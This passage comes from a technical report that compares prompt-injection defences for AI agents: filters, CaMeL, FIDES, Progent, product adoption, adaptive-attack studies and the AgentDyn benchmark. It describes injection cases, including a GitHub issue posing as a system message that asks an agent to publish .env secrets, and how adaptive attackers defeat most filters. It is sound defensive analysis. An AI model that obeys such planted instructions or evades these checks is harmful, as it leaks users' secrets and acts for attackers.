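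The package also includes AlignmentCheck, an experimental tool in which a large model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and looks for departures from the user's request. Meta tested both on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

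PromptGuard 2 stopped fewer than 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded, far below the 97.5% in Meta's own test. Many injections in tool results look like ordinary requests, which the filter no longer tries to catch. AlignmentCheck caught more attacks, but it was much slower and blocked more legitimate work. The recordings contained only one style of attack, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get past the filters.

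Microsoft's equivalent is Prompt Shields, a hosted service for customers building on Azure. According to Microsoft's documentation, one shield examines what the user types and another looks for hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages. Customers choose whether a detection blocks the request or only adds a warning to the record.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 items, of which 10 are attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items would catch about 10 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

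| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | about 10 | about 0 | 10 |
| Harmless items | about 10,000 | about 989,990 | 999,990 |

Only about one in a thousand flagged items is an attack. If the filter blocks them all, the agents lose 10,000 harmless items. If it sends them to human reviewers, the reviewers see so few attacks that they may start to approve everything. For half the flagged items to be attacks, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless item in 100,000, and raising the threshold that far would normally let more attacks through.

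False alarms also add up within a single task. At a 1% error rate, an agent that reads 50 harmless items has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, for example on newsletters full of commands to click and subscribe. The loss in Meta's test was much smaller, at less than one point of utility, so the effect depends heavily on what the agent reads. A team would need to measure false alarms on its own traffic.

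A second, slower check on flagged items can reduce false alarms. Meta does this in CodeShield, its scanner for insecure code, where a fast first pass settles about 90% of cases and a deeper analysis handles the rest. A second check for injections would have to make different mistakes from the first, or it would confirm the same false alarms.

### What the model makers ship

The defences differ more in whether they are on by default than in technique. OpenAI trains its models to follow its ranking of instructions, so customers get that protection without changing a setting. But the improved GPT-5 Mini is an internal model, so its scores do not apply to a product.

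Claude and Gemini also resist many injections as supplied. The July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 and the AgentDojo result for Gemini 3 Pro measure overall resistance and do not separate the effect of training from that of any filter around the model. Google's 2025 experiment with markers in emails is weak evidence of what Gemini products use now.

According to Microsoft's documentation, its default safety policies for text models include the shield against attacks typed by the user but not the shield for documents. A company that builds an email assistant with these defaults therefore filters its own employees' requests but not messages from strangers. *Diff Insight Report* (autotaker, 2024), a third-party log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that the listed default for the document shield changed from on to off in November 2024. It is unclear from the entry whether Microsoft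 changed the product or corrected the page.

| Defence | How customers get it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's instruction hierarchy | Part of the model | On |
| Prompt Shields for user prompts | Part of Azure's default policies | On |
| Prompt Shields for documents | Setting in Azure | Not in the default policies |
| Microsoft's Spotlighting | Preview setting in Azure | Off, unavailable for agents |
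| LlamaFirewall | Open-source package | Developers must install it |
| Meta-SecAlign | Downloadable models | Developers must choose them |

Microsoft's guardrails for agents on Azure have further gaps. They are still in preview, and they scan tool results only if the customer configures that step. A guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on its model, so a team that adds a control for one risk can lose the controls it had for others. Microsoft suggests that customers who get too many false alarms switch from blocking to recording, but guardrails for agents can only block.

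Spotlighting is a published defence that has reached a product but still sees little use in agents. Zarfati (2024) introduced the Prompt Shields filters as a preview in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* in March 2024, the same month that the spotlighting paper, which Zarfati co-wrote, appeared. The filters became generally available that September (Shao, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*), but spotlighting is still in preview. The preview uses the base64 version, which makes documents longer and more expensive to process, and references to the encoding sometimes appear in responses and confuse users.

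### Why these defences spread first

Training and filters can be added to existing products. The model maker does the training once, and customers get the result by switching to the new model, with no extra delay when the agent runs. This suits companies that rent closed models, which they cannot retrain. A filter needs only one additional call between a tool and the context, works with almost any model, and is easy to remove if it causes trouble. Neither defence requires a developer to decide which data each tool may receive or to rebuild the agent around those decisions.

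Protected base instructions and injection filters do not restrict an agent's tools or permissions, so an agent that obeys a missed injection can still use all of them. Microsoft (2025) combines hardened system prompts, Spotlighting and Prompt Shields with user consent and fixed blocks on certain actions. User consent and the fixed blocks can still prevent harm after the model has followed the attacker's text.

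## Information-flow control: CaMeL, FIDES and the move into Microsoft's agent framework

Information-flow control is designed on the assumption that an attacker will eventually fool the model. Fixed rules outside the model therefore determine which actions may run, based on the labels attached to data. An email can change what the model tries to do, but not those rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to 1970s security designs in which a small, tamper-proof program checks every access against a policy.

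The two best-known systems are CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both as versions of an older proposal, the Dual LLM pattern.

### The Dual LLM pattern and its flaw

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant's work between two models, so that it could update a to-do list from an email without following any other instructions in the email. A privileged model takes the user's request and has access to the tools, but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the framework stores the summary under a name such as $email-summary-1. The privileged model can then have the framework display $email-summary-1 without reading it.

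*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL, identifies a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but if an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the wrong person, even though its plan was sound.

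### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of Python, without seeing any untrusted data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The program has three steps:

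1. Fetch the last email.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and accept only an answer in the form of an email address.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record each value's source and who may read it. The email comes from outside, so the interpreter treats both it and the address derived from it as untrusted. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the rule for sending mail, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is already trusted under the user's policies, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

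An instruction hidden in the email can still make the quarantined model return a false address, but it cannot remove the address's tag or add a step to the program, which the planning model wrote without reading the email.

The design also benefits privacy because the company hosting the planning model receives only the user's request. A smaller model on the user's own computer could read the emails.

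### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues collected the figures that CaMeL's inventors reported. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same agent without a defence. None of the injection attacks that the design covers succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a team that pays by the token would pay almost three times as much.

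CaMeL is also slower. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes ways to use the system in companies, warns that a request can take more than ten seconds when the quarantined model processes ten emails. It recommends storing plans for common requests and using ordinary parsing code for structured data. It reports that these two changes cut token use and delay by up to half in internal tests.

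The work of adopting CaMeL may be a bigger obstacle than its cost or delay. A developer has to rewrite the agent around CaMeL's interpreter, and someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. For the office assistant, that means deciding which recipients are trusted, which files each of them may receive, and what to do when a new client writes in. The CaMeL paper lists this burden among the design's limitations, along with the risk that users tire of approval requests. Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence of its kind, but was still nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

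### Progent's rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses fixed rules and does not track where data came from. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and parameters. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to a user called alice. Progent checks every tool call against the list and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Writing such a list by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. That model can also be fooled, and Progent therefore checks each proposed change with a solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the solver tests whether a new policy P′ satisfies

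A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies a new policy if it allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other change widens the agent's permissions and needs approval.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages, which requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows so that messages can go only to that name. This change needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary.

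With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in utility. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% without later updates. Only 6% of updates needed approval. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, although a busy reviewer would probably do worse.

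Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL. In one version, users route the agent's connections through a Progent server without changing the agent's code, but this cannot protect tools built into the agent. The researchers built the integrations with LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands themselves, so their tests show that adoption is feasible, not that the makers of those products have adopted Progent.

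The simpler design also protects less. If a task requires the agent to post in a company channel, a rule can allow that channel, but Progent doesn't track whether the message contains salary figures from an email the agent read earlier. CaMeL and FIDES can catch this leak because they track the data. Progent also cannot stop attacks that use only permitted calls, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

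### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, which was developed at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label. The confidentiality label is public or secret in the simplest version, and a list of permitted readers in a more detailed one.

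When the agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is untrusted, and anything that draws on two documents is open only to people who may read both. FIDES applies the same rule to the model's output. Nobody can reliably tell which part of the context influenced an answer, so everything the model writes takes the combined label of its whole context.

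Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not authorised to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would be on both lists and the agent could send the reply without asking.

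Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to take it and its parameters are trusted.
- Data may go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people permitted to read the data.

The rule about recipients only limits what the agent can leak, so an attacker could still make the agent delete a file or send a misleading message. The rule about trusted actions covers these other cases, but it would make an email assistant almost useless if applied strictly, because the first message from a stranger would make the whole context untrusted and block every consequential action.

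FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the main model. If a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context's, FIDES stores it as a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The context stays trusted, and the main model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. For instance, the main model can have three emails summarised and post the result on Slack without reading the emails. An attacker can still corrupt the summary but cannot change where it is posted.

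Some tasks require the main model to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request that the user wants added to a calendar. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes or no answer and show the main model only that answer. The answer is too short to contain an instruction, so the policy can allow the agent to act on it. An attacker might still cause an unwanted calendar entry, but that is much less serious than controlling the agent.

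FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but it does not stop people from inferring information from the agent's choices. If an agent emails a supplier only when a secret contract has been signed, the supplier learns about the contract from the email's arrival, whatever it contains. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would block most useful actions once an agent had read anything secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated similar leaks in their own system.

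### Security and utility in Microsoft's tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES's variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded because the main model could still open a variable and read the attack. With the policy checks on, none succeeded.

That zero depends on two choices. The researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered every source of attacks, whereas a developer could easily miss one. They also inspected three cases by hand that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks, and excluded them. Across the planners they tested, such cases included calls that the policy had blocked, messages that it allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer.

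The cost in utility was high. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | No defence | Labels and checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper's main claim is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent has the same policy checks. Weighting the four types of task equally, the average completion rate is 84% with no defence, 42% with labels and checks only, and 50% with FIDES. Hiding data therefore recovers only a small part of the utility lost to the checks. These results are not directly comparable with CaMeL's 77%, which came from a stronger model and different policies.

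Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the payment because an attacker could have written the file. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks depend in this way on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A company would have to redesign such tasks, add approvals, or find a way to mark files as trusted.

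Other failures came from the model, which confused variable names or opened data it did not need. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used the variables better and raised utility on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. On average, it outperformed a basic agent with checks by 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and current models may narrow the gap further, but a better model cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

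### A blocked comment on GitHub

Microsoft released a version of FIDES in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), uses the example of an agent that sorts issues (reports of software problems) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent can read issues, read and change project files, and post public comments.

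An attacker opens an issue that looks like an ordinary report of a failed build. At the end is a paragraph, dressed up as a system message, that tells the agent to read a file called .env and post its contents as a reply. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in that file. In the example, the agent falls for the trick, and the labels on its context change as follows:

| Action | Integrity of the context | Confidentiality of the context | Outcome |
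|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives its instructions | Trusted | Public | Run begins |
| Agent reads the issue (untrusted, public) | Untrusted | Public | Allowed |
| Agent reads .env (trusted, private) | Untrusted | Private | Allowed |
| Agent tries to post a comment | Untrusted | Private | Blocked |

Reading the .env file does no harm by itself, so the framework allows it. The file is trusted because the project's developers control it, but reading it does not make the context trusted again. The comment tool accepts only public data, and the context is now private, so the framework blocks the call.

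Here the private label alone blocks the comment. The untrusted label would matter if the attacker had asked the agent to change a file, because the developer has set the file-editing tool to refuse any call from an untrusted context. The developer could set the comment tool to do the same, which would also stop an attacker from dictating a false but harmless-looking public reply. But the agent would then need approval to comment on any stranger's issue, and commenting on such issues is part of its job.

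The example is also stricter than it needs to be. Microsoft gives the agent access to project files so that it can quote code in its replies. But the file tool labels everything it returns as private, so after reading any file, even a public one, the agent cannot comment without approval. A more careful developer would label the .env file as private and published code as public. The agent's usefulness therefore depends on how finely the developer labels its data.

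Microsoft switched off one protection to keep this example clear. By default, the framework hides untrusted text from the main model, as in the original FIDES design, and a quarantined model reads the issue instead. This adds a second model call, and the main model has to work from summaries.

### What Microsoft says about the limits

The Agent Framework version is experimental and off by default. Developers can switch it on with a few lines of code, but the protection depends on labels that they must supply.

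Microsoft's May announcement and its documentation give different defaults for the output of an unlabelled tool. According to the announcement, the framework treats that output as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label an email tool gets no protection from its contents. A June 2026 version of the documentation lists the default as untrusted and public. Microsoft may have changed the default after the announcement, or one of the two sources may be wrong, so a team would need to check the version it has installed. Even the stricter default treats unlabelled data as public, so if the developer in the GitHub example had forgotten to label the file tool, the check on private data would not have stopped the passwords from appearing in a comment.

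One untrusted item also restricts the rest of the run, unless the developer explicitly removes it or hides it from the main model. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or that weaken when the framework compacts the context. Weakening labels at compaction would need care, because an attacker's text can influence the summary.

A developer can have the framework ask a person about a blocked call, as in the GitHub example, instead of refusing it. The person sees which tool the agent wants to use and which label caused the block, but not the full history of the data. Someone who wants the agent to finish could approve the comment and publish the passwords, so this setting weakens the guarantee that fixed rules provide.

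The documentation also describes a trial mode, in which the framework tracks labels but blocks nothing. Before enforcing a policy, a team can use this mode to see how much legitimate work the policy would stop. In the June version, FIDES worked only with Python, and Microsoft was still preparing .NET support.

Microsoft was still changing basic parts of FIDES in November 2026. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of the company's release notes, lists several changes in the version of 13 November. An experimental function lets applications label messages from sources other than tools, and several other changes deal with saved conversations. If an agent reloads an old conversation without its labels, it could treat an untrusted email as ordinary history. The framework now treats unlabelled history cautiously and rejects histories that are incomplete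 or altered. The benchmark tests did not raise this problem because each task was a single run.

### Adoption in other products

In May 2026, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos found that no mainstream coding agent had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, and advised companies to rely on measures they could apply immediately, such as sandboxes and limits on network access.

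Microsoft says its subsidiary GitHub has since added experimental information-flow control to Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Microsoft's description is undated but links to the May announcement, so it is more recent. Users have to start the program with a special setting, and the checks cover only selected GitHub tools. McKerchar's finding therefore still holds for Copilot's default configuration, but no longer for everything Copilot offers. For the other agents on his list, the finding describes the position in May.

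GitHub has also built a different form of the idea into Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on routine project tasks. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how the system ranks content by the author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has approved it. Merged code ranks highest, and comments from unknown users rank near the bottom. Maintainers choose a minimum level, and GitHub's gateway removes anything ranked lower before it reaches the agent.

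This is simpler than FIDES because the agent never receives the untrusted text. It suits an agent that reviews merged code, but one that sorts new issues has to read what outsiders write. GitHub suggests a lower minimum for such agents, which excludes unknown accounts but still admits regular contributors. Maintainers can also approve a single comment with an emoji reaction. The system tracks which data is private but does not yet act on it, so it cannot stop an agent from copying text from a private project to a public one. GitHub relies on a firewall, a sandbox and limits on the agent's outputs to contain such damage.

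Google has used ideas from CaMeL in Chrome, but without making fixed rules the core of the defence. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a User Alignment Critic based partly on CaMeL and the Dual LLM pattern. The critic is a separate model that receives a description of each action the agent proposes, but not the web page, and rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. Google Cloud lists it among the protections in Chrome's auto browse feature. Keeping the page from the critic makes it harder to attack, but it still relies on a model's judgement, so it cannot offer the guarantee that CaMeL's interpreter does. Chrome also has some fixed rules. For example, the agent can open a web address composed by the model only if the address is already publicly known, because an attacker could otherwise hide private data in it.

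| Product | What it has adopted | How users get it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | FIDES labels, checks and quarantined model | Experimental option |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Labels and checks for selected GitHub tools | Experimental setting |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Filtering by integrity, no enforcement of secrecy | Minimum level set for each workflow |
| Chrome auto browse | A separate model that reviews actions, plus some fixed rules | Part of the feature |

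Wider use depends partly on the makers of tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that has no agreed way to express these labels. Microsoft and GitHub have added labels to GitHub's own MCP server, which provides them on request. These labels are rough, marking everything from a public project as untrusted and everything from a private one as trusted, even if an outside contractor wrote it.

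For other servers, Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels from outside. Someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft also suggests deriving rough labels from descriptions that tools may already carry, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. The company plans to propose a standard label format to the MCP community. A team with its own agent framework would also have to write the code that carries labels between steps and checks them before each call.

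## Two tests of published defences: adaptive attackers and realistic tasks

Most published scores for these defences come from tests that their inventors ran, often on AgentDojo with a fixed set of attacks. One later project let attackers adapt to each defence, and another gave agents tasks that they could not plan in advance. Almost every defence did badly in at least one of these two tests.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

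An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations ran such attacks against twelve published defences. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules.

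The researchers used four kinds of attacker: programs that calculate which changes to a text will most affect the model, models that learn to write attacks by trial and error, search programs that vary their most successful attempts, and more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the kind they thought most likely to succeed. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a successful attack existed, even if finding it took a lot of computation.

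| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds an optimised prompt | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model | 100% |
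| Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | Filter the input | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Above 80% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. The figure for Data Sentinel instead measures how accurately the model did another task that attackers made it switch to. Its accuracy was more than 80%, about the same as that of a model without the defence.

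The researchers mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its inventors had used, so the table does not rank the defences. Some conditions also favoured the attacker. The search program that attacked the filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Anyone can get that score for PromptGuard by running a copy, but an outsider would probably learn less from Model Armor, which is a closed service. Even with limited information, however, the people in the competition produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

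Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier research on image recognition, where simple new attacks regularly broke defences that had done well against old ones. A model trained on a collection of known attacks may learn what those attacks look like, and a fixed benchmark tends to contain similar ones. In image recognition, training gave real protection only when it generated new attacks against the model as it improved. OpenAI's automated attacker for ChatGPT Atlas seems to be a step towards this kind of training.

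The researchers still consider filters useful because they are easy to deploy and they stop unsophisticated attacks. Google and Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns when they scanned the web, so filters may stop much of what agents currently encounter. A company whose agents handle payments or trade secrets has more reason to expect attackers to study its defences.

None of the twelve defences controls information flow or restricts tool calls with fixed rules, so the attackers' high success rates don't apply to CaMeL, FIDES or Progent. Five of CaMeL's ten inventors worked on this study, but it did not include CaMeL.

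### How repeated attempts add up

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for an Anthropic model from late 2025, which can be set against this formula:

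| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The attacks came from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Narisetty and colleagues describe the figures as results for coding agents, but The Decoder presents them as a general measure of resistance to strong injections.

The measured rate is close to the formula's prediction at ten attempts but far below it at one hundred. After ten attempts, 66.4% of the cases were still unbroken, and after one hundred, 37.0% were. That decline corresponds to an average success rate of about 0.65% for each further attempt, compared with 4.7% for the first. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, successes probably cluster on the easier cases, which attackers break early. Successive attempts may also be similar, so a case that resists one usually resists the next.

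The formula would have predicted that attacks would succeed in almost every case, when they failed in more than a third. But a team that planned around the 4.7% would have been much further off, and would have underestimated the risk. An attacker who can choose between many agents or many kinds of request will also look for the easy cases, and an average is a poor guide to how easy those are.

In the figures from Narisetty and colleagues, the probability of failure stops at 63%, and the rise has slowed sharply by then. The figures therefore do not show that it "climbs toward certainty under repetition", as the paper says. Its practical conclusion, that a model's own resistance reduces the number of incidents but does not limit how many can occur, is sounder.

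### Results for newer models

The figures for Opus 4.5 are now mainly of historical interest. According to TechFeed, Anthropic has replaced the older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models were scoring close to perfect on it. The new benchmark, developed with Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Results from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

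The July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from this new benchmark. Schneier on Security also gives results for other models within fifteen attempts. Opus 5's 2.0% was down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The best model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5%. Sol's 20.0% was hardly better than GPT-5.5's 20.8%, so newer models do not always resist attacks much better than the ones they replace.

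These rates are far lower than those for Opus 4.5, and some of the difference is probably real progress. But the new benchmark appears to use a fixed collection of attacks, so the 2.0% may not predict how Opus 5 would fare against attackers who study it for weeks.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. For Opus 5 working in a browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios.

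Some low percentages are shares of individual attacks that succeeded. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The success rate was 1.4% against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, compared with 8.0% against the model alone. A rate of 1.4% is an average of 1.4 successes per 100 attempts, so the attacker may have succeeded at least once in many of the environments.

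### Tasks an agent cannot plan in advance

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can still do realistic work with defences in place. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects on GitHub, and daily life. It pairs each task with the nine or ten attacks written for its category, for a total of 560 attack cases.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill of $600. The bank's tool replies that payments above $500 need verification and that it has emailed a code. The agent now has to search the inbox, find the code and enter it, although the user never mentioned email. Situations of this kind occur throughout AgentDyn, and they cause two problems for defences:

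- The agent has to change its plan. A defence that fixes the list of permitted tools at the start may have left out the inbox, because nothing in the request suggested that the agent would need it.
- The agent has to follow an instruction from a tool result. A defence that removes or ignores every such instruction also removes the bank's.

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, and few contain useful instructions from third parties. Wang and colleagues also criticised the common benchmarks for this weakness. AgentDojo's tasks are shorter than AgentDyn's, with an average of 3.5 steps compared with 7.1, and they offer about 20 tools compared with 33.

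Li and colleagues also restricted where attackers could put their text. In their tests, for example, an injection on a web page can appear in an advertisement but not in the owner's writing. AgentDojo sometimes places the injection in the main text, where even a person might not be able to tell whether the owner meant it.

### Useful agents and secure agents in AgentDyn

The main results for GPT-4o, and for the Llama model on which Meta-SecAlign is based, were:

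| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o) | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Protect AI's detector | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
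| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

With every model tested, CaMeL stopped all the attacks but completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to its design, because CaMeL writes its whole program from the user's request and cannot add a step when the bank asks for a code. Since it completed no tasks, blocking every attack is not evidence that it provides useful security. More carefully written policies might improve the results, but the program would still be fixed in advance.

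Two of the filters, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard, could not distinguish the bank's instruction from an attacker's, and removed so much that the agent could hardly work. PromptGuard 2 looks only for explicit tricks, and did not reduce utility when there was no attack. But it missed most attacks, and when it detected one, it discarded the entire tool result, including information the agent needed. An attacker could use such a filter to stop an agent from working without taking control of it.

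DRIFT also plans at the start, but a second model can approve departures from the plan. This let it complete 30% of the tasks while keeping attack success below 1%. Progent can update its rules too, but it had difficulty choosing the right permissions with so many tools. Over a long task, its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful.

Meta-SecAlign had the best balance, and Li and colleagues consider it much more viable for real use. But the comparison with the undefended Llama model is hard to interpret. Utility rose from 10% to 55%, far more than resistance to injections could explain. The original model was poor at these tasks, and probably also at carrying out an attacker's instructions, so its 11.9% attack success rate may understate how easily attackers could influence it. Meta-SecAlign's 9.0% is still more than four times its AgentDojo rate, which adaptive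 attackers raised to 96%.

### Limits of the AgentDyn results

Li and colleagues chose old models for the main table because newer ones have probably been trained on the benchmark's attack. That attack is a single well-known template that presents the attacker's request as an important message from the user. When newer models had no defence, it succeeded 5.0% of the time against GPT-5.1, 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% against GPT-5-mini. Attacks that the researchers adapted by hand to the scenarios raised these rates only to between 2% and 6%.

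Defences still reduced utility with newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRIFT reduced attack success from 0.9% to 0.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 71.7% to 28.3%. Few teams would use a defence with these results. A stronger attacker might change that decision, so a realistic benchmark with weak attacks is not enough to determine whether a defence is worth the lost utility.

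The researchers also told every agent to complete its tasks without asking the user for confirmation. Without this instruction, agents often stopped to ask when they met something unexpected, such as a request for a verification code, and the benchmark had no user to answer. This makes the test harsher than many real deployments. CaMeL, for instance, is designed to ask the user when its policies would block an action. Some of the defences might complete more tasks if a person were available, though that person would have to handle the interruptions.

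With only 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 percentage points, so Spotlighting's 55.0% differs by one task from the 53.3% without a defence. The large differences, such as those for CaMeL and the two strict filters, do not depend on one or two tasks.

### Are rule-based defences ready to deploy?

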